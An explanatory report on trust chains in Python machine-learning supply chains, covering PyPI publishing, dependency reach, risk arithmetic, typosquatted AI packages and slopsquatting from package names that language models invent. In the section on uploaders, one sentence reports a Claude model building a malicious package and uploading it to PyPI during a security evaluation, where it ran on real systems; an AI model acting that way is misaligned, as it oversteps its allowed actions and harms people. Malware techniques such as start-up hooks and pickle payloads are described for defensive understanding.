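# Trust chains in machine-learning deployment: how a compromised registry or uploader reaches frameworks and applications

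## How a machine-learning application comes to run code written by strangers

Machine-learning applications consist mostly of code that their developers did not write. A team that builds a chatbot or an image classifier writes its own code on top of a framework, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or Hugging Face's transformers, which provides ready-made code for training or running models. The framework relies on smaller libraries, which rely on others, and almost all of this code is downloaded from public services to which anyone may contribute. Security researchers call this arrangement the software supply chain. It is also a chain of trust, because whoever runs the application depends on the developers of the framework and of each library, the service that distributes the files, and everyone who holds a key for publishing there.

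Warnings about this chain often assume that a compromise at any link compromises the whole chain. Whether this is true depends on how each link can affect the next, and therefore on how the software is installed.

A package is a bundle of code published under a name and a version number. A registry stores packages and distributes them by name. Most machine-learning developers work in Python, whose main registry is the Python Package Index (PyPI), run by the non-profit Python Software Foundation. An installer, such as pip or uv, runs on the developer's machine, where it chooses versions and fetches packages. It finds them through an index, which is the list of packages at one address. PyPI has an index, and so do others. PyTorch's index also lists packages from other publishers, including the web framework fastapi and Nvidia's libraries for its graphics processors.

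### From one command to a folder full of packages

Suppose a developer writes a small program that summarises documents, and tells pip to install transformers for it. pip first fetches the project's page from the index. The page links to the files of every version, and pip picks a version, by default the newest stable one that fits the developer's version of Python. A log from piwheels (2026), a service that builds Python packages for Raspberry Pi computers, shows this step for a package called filelock. That machine was set up with two indexes, and pip searched both. Searching several indexes is convenient, but it allows dependency confusion, in which the installer takes a package from a public index when the user meant one of the same name from another.

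Next, pip reads which other packages the chosen version needs. The PyPI Stats page for *transformers* lists nine for version 5.4.0, bringing the total to ten packages: huggingface-hub, numpy, packaging, pyyaml, regex, safetensors, tokenizers, tqdm and typer, plus *transformers* itself. Hugging Face maintains huggingface-hub, safetensors and tokenizers, and the other six each come from a separate project, so the developer already depends on seven publishers.

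These nine packages have their own requirements. For example, huggingface-hub needs filelock, a small library that stops two programs from writing to the same file at once. A package installed only because another package needs it is called a transitive dependency. The installer keeps collecting these until it finds no new names and has a version of each that works with every package that requires it. According to its PyPI page, transformers also needs PyTorch 2.4 or later, which is not among the nine and has its own requirements.

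Larger tools tend to have more dependencies. vLLM, an engine for serving language models to many users, declares 92 dependencies in version 0.23.0 and has a single maintainer account, according to depscope's *vllm* page. transformers was among the 89 that depscope showed for version 0.20.0, so anyone who installs vLLM also gets everything transformers needs. Such counts can overstate what gets installed, because packages also declare optional dependencies, which an installer skips unless the user asks for them. They also leave out the dependencies' own dependencies. *PyPitfall* (2025), a study of vulnerabilities in PyPI's dependency network, notes that one package may depend on hundreds of others. Willison (2026) had pip list everything that would be installed with two tools, datasette and llm, and the list ran to 519 lines, with several lines for each package.

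Then pip downloads the files. Some are wheels, which are ready to copy into place, and some are source archives, which the developer's machine has to build first. pip compares each file with a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, that the index supplies. According to PyPI's *Common questions*, the hash is meant to confirm that the file is the one the project's maintainer uploaded. A malicious file uploaded from a stolen account also passes this check, because its hash is correct. Finally, pip unpacks everything into a folder where Python will look for it.

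The same command may install different code a week later, since any of these packages may have a new version. PyPI's *Incident Report* on the 2026 attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx, two widely used packages, recommends lock files for this reason. A lock file records exact versions and hashes, and the installer accepts only packages that match them.

When the summarising program runs, transformers usually also fetches a trained model from a model hub, a service that stores trained models along with their code and settings. The Hugging Face Hub holds more than a million models for transformers alone. Some model file formats can contain code, so the hub is a second route by which strangers' code can reach the application.

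### Who may publish on PyPI

Anyone with an account, a verified email address and a second login factor, such as a phone code or a USB key, can publish on PyPI. PyPI now rejects email addresses that it identifies as disposable. It also rejects new project names that match a module in Python's standard library, are too similar to an existing project's name, are banned by the administrators or are already registered by another user. In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) reported that it now also flags likely typosquats, which are packages with names that people easily mistake for known ones. PyPI also checks files at upload and rejects badly formed ones.

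None of this examines what the code does. PyPI investigates a package only after it has gone live and somebody has reported it. The Python Software Foundation (2026) called this "reactive-only review" when it announced $1.5 million in funding from Anthropic, part of which it plans to spend on tools that review every upload automatically.

After a project's first upload, more people and systems tend to gain the right to publish new versions. The project's owners can add other owners and maintainers, who can all upload. Each of them can create an API token, a stored secret that lets its holder publish until somebody revokes it. A token can cover one project or every project in the account. Some projects give the token to a release pipeline, an automated process that builds the package from source and publishes it. Others have moved to Trusted Publishing, PyPI's replacement for stored tokens.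 An uploader is therefore any person, account or automated process that can publish a new version. PyPI can check that an upload carries a valid token, but it cannot check whether the rightful owner sent it.

The uploader can also be an AI model. In July 2026, BleepingComputer reported, in a story listed on Toolradar, that one of Anthropic's Claude models had built a malicious package and uploaded it to PyPI during a botched security evaluation. The package ran on 15 real systems.

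Uploaders cannot replace one file with another, however, because PyPI never lets anyone reuse a filename, even after the owner deletes and recreates the project. They could still add new files to an old version until July 2026, when PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). An attacker with a stolen token therefore has to publish a new version or add a file to a very recent one, and mostly reaches people whose installers take the latest release.

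### Three moments at which package code can run

A source archive's build instructions can be a Python program, in which case the installer runs the author's code before the user has done anything with the package. OffSeq's *nebulallm (PyPI) · Malicious Code* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which version 1.4.3 of nebulallm, a typosquat, overrode the normal install step to run harmful code. Building a package can also require installing others. When piwheels (2025) set out to build turbodiffusion from source, pip first had to install five other packages, including PyTorch, just for the build. Wheels need no build, so developers can avoid this kind of attack by having the installer accept only wheels.

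**At import.** Strangers' code ordinarily runs when a program imports a package. Python runs the package's top-level code, which usually imports further packages, whose code runs too. One line in the summarising program can run code from dozens of publishers. Python doesn't isolate packages from one another, so tqdm, which draws progress bars, can read the same files and passwords as the framework that uses it. An accidental flaw in a package can therefore do as much damage as malicious code. *Understanding Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) points to flaws in transformers and in llama-index, a library that connects language models to data, that could let attackers remotely run code of their choice.

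Python reads certain .pth files each time it starts. Their purpose is to add folders to the places where Python looks for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with an import statement. A file used to run code this way is called a start-up hook. Most developers do not realise that this mechanism exists, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog.

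In November 2026, two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a library for building AI agents, appeared on PyPI. OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) reports that versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 contained a credential stealer, malware that collects passwords, keys and tokens and sends them to an attacker. The malware ran every time Python started in the affected environment, even if nothing imported the package.

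A transitive dependency that the application never uses can still do harm through a start-up hook. Even if the package is several levels down, Python runs its hook before the application's first line, and again whenever any other Python program starts in the same environment.

### What attackers find on these machines

Package code runs with the rights of whoever started Python, so an attacker gains whatever access that user has. In machine learning this access is often broad, because teams train and serve models on rented cloud machines and keep the cloud account's credentials in files or in environment variables, the named settings that a running program can read. The agent-framework stealer searched both, along with the environments of other running programs. It then requested fresh access tokens from GitHub Actions and Azure DevOps, two services that build and test software, and from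 the identity service of Microsoft's cloud. OpenSourceMalware considers this combination especially dangerous on build machines, since even a short-lived token is useful to a thief who uses it immediately.

Applications built on commercial language models also hold a key for the model provider, and the provider bills the key's owner for whatever a thief does with it. Training data and customers' documents may be on the same disk. An intruder can also use the graphics processors, which are expensive to rent, for other work such as mining cryptocurrency.

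Developers' machines may also hold tokens for publishing packages, which attackers want. PyPI's account of the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks describes a cycle in which malware in one popular package collects tokens from the developers who install it, and the attackers use those tokens to put malware into the next package. Larson (2026) uses the heading "Secrets are the target" to sum up the year's attacks on the Python world in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*.

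### The size of PyPI and of its staff

In March 2026, piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026) counted 736,344 PyPI projects with at least one version, up from 311,063 in 2021. A PyPI project is a name together with all the versions under it. The registry now holds about 9.9 million releases.

PyPI's growth has sped up. Its review of 2025 gives more than 130,000 new projects for the year, or roughly 360 a day, and more than 3.9 million new files. The incident report on LiteLLM, from the spring of 2026, gives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and Larson, the foundation's resident security developer, put the figure at over 900 soon afterwards. AI agents that install packages for users add to the load. *How AWS Powers PyPI and the PSF* (PyPI, 2026) lists them among the causes of a 69% rise in PyPI's cloud spending between July 2025 and July 2026. Even at the 2025 rate, reviewing every new file would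 mean checking more than 10,000 a day, which partly explains why PyPI has waited for reports.

PyPI processed more than 2,000 such malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. The Python Software Foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for June 10, 2026* (2026) list about 306 reports for May 2026 alone. By then, when trusted outside researchers reported a package, PyPI could automatically quarantine it, temporarily blocking installation before any employee had looked at it. In May this happened to 173 of 233 reported packages, or 74%. The Python Software Foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for March 11, 2026* (2026) show 56% for February.

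The median malicious package in May was available for about 1.3 hours before PyPI acted. One in ten was available for about 66 hours or longer. Both figures cover only malware that somebody noticed, and some probably goes unnoticed for a long time. Scans of older material that same month found malicious packages that had been on PyPI for years, a few since 2017.

Very few people do this work. Durbin (2025), then the foundation's director of infrastructure, listed four staff who supported PyPI; Durbin has since left. In August 2026 PyPI reported that one and a half full-time employees handled feature development, security reports and daily maintenance, and one more handled support requests. It called the gap between demand and staff a risk to Python packaging. Hopper (2026), in *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*, identifies Mike Fiedler as the only full-time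 safety employee. He works with a handful of volunteer administrators and outside reporters, and a grant from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, pays for his post. Fiedler spent much of May 2026 at conferences. The automatic quarantine kept running, but about 80 reports were still waiting for review at the start of June.

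## Does a break at any link compromise the whole chain?

For testing claims about supply chains, it is more useful to define trust as exposure than in the usual sense of believing that someone is honest. A trusts B if B can change what A's program does without A's consent to that particular change. The developer of the summarising program agreed to install transformers, but nobody asks the developer's permission when the next version of filelock behaves differently. The developer therefore trusts filelock's maintainers, probably without having heard of them.

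Trust in this sense depends on how the developer installs software. Someone who keeps the same copy of filelock for a year is not exposed to what its maintainers do during that year. In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) counted these trust relationships for npm, the main JavaScript registry. For each package, they listed every package it depends on, directly or indirectly, and everyone with the right to publish one of those dependencies. They called these the "implicitly trusted" packages and maintainers.

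### Trusted and trustworthy

Developers trust any supplier that could harm them, but it is much harder to establish that the supplier is trustworthy, meaning that it won't. The classic demonstration is *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix. The lecture uses the example of a compiler, which turns human-readable source code into a program that a computer can run.

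Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled Unix's login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so Thompson made a second alteration that inserted both changes whenever the compiler compiled a new copy of itself. After compiling the altered source once, Thompson could restore the original source code. Every later compiler built from that clean source would still contain the back door, and so would every login program it compiled.

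The lecture's moral is that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Hardly anyone can follow this literally, because that would mean writing their own compiler and operating system. The lecture's subtitle is more practical. It suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting a statement that it is free of malicious code.

The altered compiler was real. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023), a post on the blog research!rsc, reproduces its 1975 code, which is 99 lines plus a 20-line script. Another Unix group, PWB, copied the compiler, which then added the back door to the group's login program. The group noticed a problem only because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself.

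Package registries leave a similar gap between the source code people can read and the file they run. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that npm does not require a package to link to a public source repository, and neither does PyPI. Someone with a stolen account can therefore publish malware while the project's public source code stays clean.

### What a check on a file can show

A developer may want to know whether a file is unaltered, who made it and whether it is safe. Each question needs different evidence, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

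A hash can show that a file has not changed since somebody recorded the hash, but not who made the file. A signature can show who made it if the signer has kept the key safe. Unlike ordinary signatures, attestations also identify the repository and release pipeline that produced the file, but they do not show what the code does. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a compromised pipeline can insert malicious code and still issue valid signatures, because the legitimate build system did produce the file.

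In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) wrote a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, an engine for training and running machine-learning models. The extension could read and change a model's internal numbers during training. It used the same kinds of operation as legitimate extensions, and five malware scanners did not flag it. A signature on such an extension would be valid even though the code is malicious.

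Reproducible builds let an independent party check that a file matches its source code by building the package again and comparing the results bit by bit. This can expose a release pipeline that adds something that isn't in the source. It would not expose Thompson's back door if both parties used the altered compiler, because both would get the same bad file. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the comparison doesn't work at all for trained models, because two runs of the same training produce different numbers.

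To find out whether a file is safe, somebody has to examine what its code does. Even then, the answer is a judgement and applies only to the version they examined.

### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that one break compromises the whole chain rests on three premises:

1. Code from a dependency runs with the application's own permissions.
2. Whoever controls an upstream link chooses that code.
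3. Installers accept new versions without review.

If all of these assumptions are true, whoever controls one link effectively controls the application. They are broadly true of a developer who installs packages with pip's default settings, but there are serious objections to each.

Developers can limit the damage from a malicious package by running the application in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections it can reach. The package cannot steal the key to a company's cloud account if that key is kept outside the sandbox. But it can still reach everything the application needs, which for a chatbot includes users' messages and usually a key for the model provider.

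Protecting an application from its own dependencies would require a separate sandbox for each package, or at least for the risky ones. Rahaman and colleagues explain that machine-learning frameworks have to let outside code plug in because there are too many kinds of processor for any framework to support them all. That code has to work directly on the memory that holds the model, because copying data across a sandbox boundary would cancel much of the speed that the specialized processor provides. A developer could perhaps isolate a library that reads configuration files, but could hardly isolate one that multiplies matrices on a graphics processor.

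The first premise also requires the dependency's code to run, and much of it doesn't. Ding and Stevens (2026), in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, cite an earlier finding that over 70% of the code in an average Python project's dependencies never runs. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, similarly argue that a model that scanners have flagged as unsafe to load poses little risk if nobody loads it. This is a good objection for accidental flaws, which are often harmless in functions that the application never calls.

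A dependency that is never imported can still be dangerous, because an attacker can use a start-up hook instead of code that runs only on import. *ADK Arena* (2026), a study of 51 frameworks for building AI agents, found that 8 of 54 dependencies between frameworks were declared but never imported. A malicious start-up hook would run in these 8 cases, even though code that runs on import would not.

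The second premise is true of some links and only partly true of others. Anyone who can publish a package can decide everything in its next version without the other maintainers' agreement. In July 2018, someone used a maintainer's stolen login to publish a version of the npm package eslint-scope that tried to send users' files to a remote server. In the case of another npm package, event-stream, an attacker persuaded the existing maintainer to grant publishing rights, then removed the maintainer from the project. Someone who can only propose changes to the source code has less power, because a maintainer has to accept and release them. An attack is still possible, because the maintainer may miss what a change does.

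Even an uploader cannot replace files already on PyPI, so an application that pins its dependencies to fixed versions keeps running the code it already had. This is the strongest objection to the third premise, and it holds for as long as the versions stay fixed, provided they were clean to begin with. A developer who pins versions on the day of an attack may pin one that contains malware.

Many projects don't require exact versions of their dependencies. Of the 1,223 dependency specifications in the *ADK Arena* frameworks, 35.0% named an exact version and 25.5% accepted any version. Even when a developer names exact versions of direct dependencies, the dependencies of those packages can still change unless the developer uses a lock file. Projects that stay on old versions also miss repairs to known flaws, as Zimmermann and colleagues observe.

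Developers have far too much code to read each new version before installing it. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that checking one new release of each of npm's 400 most popular packages would mean reading more than 100,000 changed lines. Cesarano and Monperrus measured 48 open-source projects that a large AI system might use. The projects contained 82.6 million lines of code and brought in 11,508 further packages with another 309 million lines, nearly four times as many. Few applications use all 48 projects, but even a small part of this code is more than most teams could read.

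There is also little evidence that developers check what they download. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code for uses of 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, and found references in more than 5,000 repositories. When they analysed the recurring patterns in the Python code, they found no case of a program verifying a model's origin or cleaning the model before use. Review makes the third premise false only where someone examines the exact file that the installer will fetch, for indirect dependencies as well as direct ones.

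A break at one link gives the attacker control of only the applications that fetch the altered version and run it before anyone stops them. By default, these can be a large share of the applications that depend on the package, but they are rarely all of them.

### The chance of at least one compromise

Even if each supplier is very reliable, a long list of suppliers may not be. Suppose that an application has n suppliers, that each has the same chance p of a compromise within a year, and that what happens to one has no effect on the others. The chance that a given supplier gets through the year safely is 1 − p. The chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one compromise is

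1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose there are 200 suppliers, each with a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that none is compromised is 0.999^200, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance that at least one is.

Real values of n are easier to find than real values of p. The average npm package in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues relied on about 40 maintainers. Ding and Stevens wrote replacements for about 40 popular Python libraries, using only Python's standard library, and found that the originals brought in 88 further packages from 128 PyPI accounts. The table applies the formula to these counts and to the assumed 200. The yearly risks are also assumed, and the results vary enormously with them.

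| Suppliers | 0.01% a year each | 0.1% a year each | 1% a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 33% |
| 128 | 1.3% | 12% | 72% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 18% | 87% |

These figures give the chance that an attacker compromises a supplier, but the application must also fetch the bad version to be compromised. If it does so in only one case out of ten, perhaps because its developers update rarely, p in the formula falls to a tenth of its value. With 200 suppliers at 0.1%, the risk to the application then drops from 18% to about 2%, the same reduction as from a tenfold improvement in every supplier's security.

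The assumption of independence is harder to defend. One person often maintains several packages, and one stolen login can expose them all, so n should count suppliers rather than packages. Suppliers also share tools. The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 began with a security scanner that many projects used. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that a single build system may publish Python packages, export trained models and deploy the finished service, so one break would reach all three.

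A shared tool can lower or raise the estimated chance of at least one compromise. If each supplier's 0.1% risk came entirely from one tool that all 200 used, that chance would be 0.1% instead of 18%, but all 200 suppliers would be compromised at once. If the shared tool instead added a 1% risk on top of the suppliers' separate risks, the chance would rise from 18% to 19%.

The chance of a very large incident changes far more. With 200 independent suppliers at 0.1% each, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a trillion. With the shared tool, it is at least 1%. This may make little difference to a single application, since one malicious package can do as much damage as ten, but it matters a great deal to everyone who has to respond to the incident.

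Attacks can also spread from one supplier to the next, as in the cycle of token theft that PyPI described. When they do, the first compromise raises the risk to the remaining suppliers. A yearly average hides this increase because most of the year's risk may fall within a few weeks.

### A few packages reach most of the others

The formula also treats all suppliers alike, although some affect far more software than others. Zimmermann and colleagues measured this on npm, using data up to April 2018. The average package had 2.8 direct dependencies, up from 1.3 in 2011, but relied on about 80 packages once indirect dependencies were included. The researchers also counted how many packages depended on each one, which they called its reach. Each of the top five reached more than 134,000 of npm's 676,539 packages. Together, 20 maintainers could reach more than half of the registry.

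Attackers did not need to target the packages with the widest reach. The event-stream package, which they compromised, reached 5,466 others, and 1,165 packages had at least as great a reach.

The npm figures may not apply to Python, because JavaScript developers are known for using many tiny packages. However, *PyPitfall* analysed 378,573 PyPI packages and found an average of 2.6 direct dependencies, close to npm's figure. It also reports an average of 129.6 indirect dependencies, but this cannot be compared with npm's 80 because it counts a package again each time it appears by a different route. Only 57,767 different packages appeared anywhere in these dependency trees.

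The newest results for PyPI show much stronger concentration. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) uses a February 2026 snapshot of 718,750 packages and scores packages from 0 to 10 for recent maintenance. It estimates the impact of a package's score rising to 10 or falling to 0 by multiplying the change in score by the number of packages that depend on that package, directly or indirectly, plus the package itself. About 80% of the combined impact came from 730 packages, or 0.10% of the total.

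This model is about neglect, not attacks, and it gives an unused package the same weight as a popular one. Reach matters for both neglect and attacks, though, so the result is a reasonable guide to where a malicious release could spread furthest. Worryingly, 311 of the 730 packages (42.6%) appeared to have a single maintainer. The researchers inferred this from who owns the source repository, which can miss other people who help or hold publishing rights.

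Machine-learning software also has a few hubs. Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, mapped the dependencies among 13,486 packages for language models on PyPI and npm. They found that 72% of the dependency trees had fewer than five packages, but the five best-connected packages averaged 1,207 dependents each. A flaw in the transformers package could affect more than 1,300 packages, about a tenth of the total. The map excludes general-purpose tools, so it probably understates how many dependencies these packages share.

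*ADK Arena* examined 51 agent frameworks, 38 of which required pydantic, a general-purpose library that checks whether data has the expected form. The most connected agent framework, LangChain, had links from only 14 of the others. In 40 of the 54 links between frameworks, one framework's code imported another without declaring it as a dependency, so a developer who looked only at the declared dependencies would miss the connection.

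*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code of 52 open language models and found 482 different packages. Only 11% appeared in more than ten of the repositories, while 60.1% appeared in one. PyTorch was in more than 40. The count includes modules that come with Python, such as the one for reading JSON files, so some of the overlap between repositories comes from using the same language rather than from choosing the same suppliers.

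A break at most links would affect very few applications, while a break at pydantic or PyTorch could affect a large part of the field. This concentration also makes protection more practical, despite the large number of packages. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that vetting npm's 1,500 most depended-upon packages would cut the number of unvetted packages behind an average installation to a tenth. But reviewers would have to vet every new release, and an attacker could still target an unvetted package.

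## Packages with misleading names

An attacker who cannot break into an established package can publish a new one and wait for people to install it by mistake. PyPI gives almost any unused name to the first person who registers it, but developers tend to assume that a package's name identifies its publisher. Someone who sees a package called deepseekai may well think it comes from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company.

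npm gives organisations some protection through scopes, which are prefixes that only their owner can use. For example, only the Ember project, which makes a web framework, can publish packages whose names start with @ember/. PyPI has no equivalent.

Attackers use misleading package names in several ways. In typosquatting, the name closely resembles that of an existing package, and the attacker hopes users will mistype the real name or overlook the difference. In brand impersonation, the attacker uses the name of a company or product that has no official package, or has one under a different name, so a user can type the name correctly and still get malware. The newest method is slopsquatting, in which an attacker registers a name that language models tend to invent when they write code.

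### Measuring how close two names are

Tools that look for typosquats usually measure edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one name and the first j characters of the other. If the last characters of these two pieces match, they cost nothing, so D(i, j) = D(i − 1, j − 1). If they differ, the distance is

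D(i, j) = 1 + min[D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1)]

where the options are to delete a character, insert one or substitute one. When one piece is empty, the distance is simply the length of the other.

IQT's *pypi-scan*, a tool that searches PyPI for typosquats, uses the example of colourama, an imitation of the real package colorama. Deleting the u from colourama gives colorama, so the edit distance between the two names is 1.

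Edit distance works less well when the attacker rearranges a name. For example, python-nmap and nmap-python contain the same two words but are 10 edits apart, out of a maximum of 11 for names of that length. pypi-scan therefore checks separately for swapped words, and also for names that sound alike. Brand impersonation is even harder to catch. gptplus, a fake package for using OpenAI's models, is six edits from openai, the company's real Python library, whose name has only six letters.

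Name similarity also flags many innocent packages, since short, memorable names are scarce. *Finding similar package names* reports that when deps.dev compared every pair of names, the results were mostly noise. The service now compares names only with those of the most popular packages, which still gives about 5,500 similar pairs on PyPI. *TypoSmart* (2025) reports that its detection system cuts false alarms by 70.4% by also checking information about each package.

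### PyPI's name checks and their false alarms

PyPI's test for names too similar to an existing project's is much narrower than a test based on edit distance. It ignores punctuation such as hyphens and treats look-alike characters, such as l and 1, as the same. In *Typo squatting on PyPI*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, a user found that PyPI refused mcp-shield but let them start registering automta, which is two edits from the real package automat.

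Even this narrow test blocks honest developers. In *PyPI – Package name "too similar" to an existing project*, a developer could not publish a small web-search tool as multisearch, and the error message did not identify the similar project. In *"too similar" error with namespace project*, PyPI refused the name pygim to a developer who had already published pygim-common and intended pygim to be the main package of the same project.

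PyPI bans names from Python's standard library to protect newcomers who try to install a module they already have. The ban also stopped Matěj, in *Allow nntplib on PyPI*, from taking over a module that Python was dropping. Administrators can lift such a block on request. They have also banned the names of some packages they removed, and users in *Checking if a package name is allowed or forbidden/reserved on PyPI* could not find a way to check whether a name was banned.

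A stricter test would catch more typosquats but also cause more of these disputes. One participant in the typosquatting thread suggested that pip warn users about names that nearly match those of the 500 or so most popular packages. Another replied that pip's maintainers would have to deal with complaints from the owners of every harmless package that triggered a warning.

Name checks also did little against an attack in March 2024, when many different accounts uploaded typosquats in bulk. According to *PyPI 大规模伪造包名攻击* (2024), by the Chinese security company QiAnXin, the first wave came on 26 March, PyPI removed the packages the next day after QiAnXin reported them, and the attacker uploaded another batch that evening. Birney's *Typosquatting Cyberattack on PyPI Suspends New User and Project Creation* reports that PyPI then temporarily stopped accepting new projects and users. The malicious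 names included several misspellings of tensorflow.

In *CHASE*, Toda and Mori (2026) analysed a package called ethereim that fetched its code from the same domain as the packages in QiAnXin's report. During installation, it checked whether the machine ran Windows, decrypted a hidden instruction and used it to download further code. QiAnXin suspected that the final program belonged to a malware family that steals browser data and cryptocurrency details. The suspension stopped the uploads but also shut out every honest newcomer, so PyPI can hardly use it as a routine defence.

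### Fake packages for popular AI products

New AI products attract impersonators because many people want to try them and few know the official package's name. Attackers exploit the same confusion with fake repositories on model hubs.

In November 2024 the security company Kaspersky reported two such packages on PyPI, gptplus and claudeai-eng. Their descriptions promised access to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude. According to Kaspersky's *JarkaStealer in PyPI repository*, both connected to a demo version of ChatGPT instead, so users got answers and had little reason to be suspicious. The packages also downloaded JarkaStealer, a program that takes screenshots and steals browser data and login sessions for services such as Telegram and Discord. They installed Java, which the malware needed, if the machine lacked it. The malware ran only when someone used the package.

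The two packages, gptplus and claudeai-eng, had been on PyPI for about a year, since November 2023. Lakshmanan (2024), in *ChatGPT, Claude Impersonators Deliver JarkaStealer via Python Libraries*, reports 1,748 downloads of gptplus and 1,826 of claudeai-eng, a total of 3,574. Kaspersky (2024) reports more than 1,700 downloads in over 30 countries, a figure that seems to apply to each package separately, and says that all the victims appeared to be individuals.

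Positive Technologies' *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index* reports that someone uploaded two fake DeepSeek packages on 29 January 2025, during a surge of interest in DeepSeek. They uploaded deepseeek at 15:52:58 UTC and deepseekai at 16:13:10. After Positive Technologies reported the packages, PyPI quarantined both at 16:21:32, about 29 minutes after the first upload and about eight minutes after the second.

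The packages deepseeek and deepseekai stole environment variables, but only after the user typed the command deepseeek or deepseekai. PyPI recorded 222 downloads in the short time they were available, of which only 18 came from pip. Another 18 came from a program that copies PyPI's contents to other servers, and the rest came from browsers, scripts and other tools. There may therefore have been very few victims, and Positive Technologies calls the attack relatively harmless. In OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, one contributor to the entry *MAL-2025-1971* filed deepseekai under a generic label for security tests.

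Kaspersky suggests checking the age of the uploader's account, since the account behind gptplus was a couple of days old when it was used to publish the packages. This would not have helped with deepseeek, because its uploader's account was created in June 2023, although it had been inactive since.

Three packages falsely presented as development kits for Alibaba's AI Labs appeared on 19 May 2025: aliyun-ai-labs-snippets-sdk, ai-labs-snippets-sdk and aliyun-ai-labs-sdk. Aliyun is the Chinese name of Alibaba's cloud service. The security company ReversingLabs found that the packages contained none of the promised functions. They were available for less than 24 hours, and ReversingLabs estimates that they were downloaded about 1,600 times in total.

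In two of the three packages, the attacker hid the malicious code in a PyTorch model file. ReversingLabs suspects that the attacker did this because security scanners were only beginning to examine model files. These files can contain code, stored in Python's pickle format, that runs when a program loads the model. Importing the package loaded the model, and the code then collected the user's name, the machine's network address and the Git settings file. It also looked for the name of the user's organisation in the settings of AliMeeting, a video-conferencing program popular in China, which suggests that the attacker was targeting Chinese developers.

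JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* (2025) reports that the uploader of two of the packages used the name ai-aliyun and sent the stolen data to storage on Alibaba's cloud. A developer checking the uploader's name or an administrator checking the network traffic would have seen an apparent link to Alibaba.

Many of the fake packages from 2026 imitate no particular product. Vulners' *MAL-2026-5796 Malicious code in llmfree (PyPI)* (2026) and OSV's *MAL-2026-5821* (2026) record two packages from June, llmfree and pyptllm, that tried to download and run a malicious program during installation. The October typosquat, nebulallm, fetched a script and then a Windows library. OffSeq does not identify the package it was supposed to imitate. These three names only suggest a connection to large language models, so there is no original to compare them with.

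Other fake packages don't do harm right away. OSV's *MAL-2026-5090* (2026) describes neuralforge-ml, whose functions only appeared to work. From version 0.9.9, it could also send data out, but only under certain conditions, which would make the theft easy to miss in a test.

Some packages in these databases are less clearly malicious. The nebulix-ai package in OSV's *MAL-2026-4758* (2026) sent its users' login tokens and data to its author's databases, which a badly designed chat service might also do. Hacktron's *nvtorch-oot-nightly @99999.0.1* (2026) lists a package with a PyTorch-like name as malicious but also classes it as a probable security test. Counts of malicious packages may therefore include some that were not meant to cause harm.

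### Names that language models invent

Language models sometimes write code that requires a package that doesn't exist. Anyone can then register the name, and developers who follow the model's instructions will install whatever that person has published.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of the problem. The researchers gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript. Some tasks were questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected 576,000 code samples, asked each model which packages its code needed, and compared the answers with the package names on PyPI and npm.

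Of the 2.23 million packages that the models recommended, 19.7% did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, and GPT-3.5 had 5.76%. Among open models, a small version of DeepSeek had the lowest rate, 13.63%.

An attacker needs package names that models will invent again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and reran each ten times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. A filter for typosquats would miss most of these names, because only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two edits of a real package, and 48.6% were at least six edits away.

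Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same tasks to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The share of invented packages ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. These commercial models were no better than the best one in the earlier study, but the open model DeepSeek V3.2, at 4.80%, had caught up with them. The rates for Python alone were higher, from 4.38% to 5.95%.

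Such rates depend heavily on what researchers count as an invention. Churilov's earlier versions gave rates about a quarter higher, partly because they counted correct import statements in which a module's name differs from its package's name. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found an average rate of 24.7% for Python. Counting modules that come with Python as inventions would have raised the figure to 32.3%. Even without them, small models do far worse than the leading ones. Nearly half of the packages that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model recommended did not exist.

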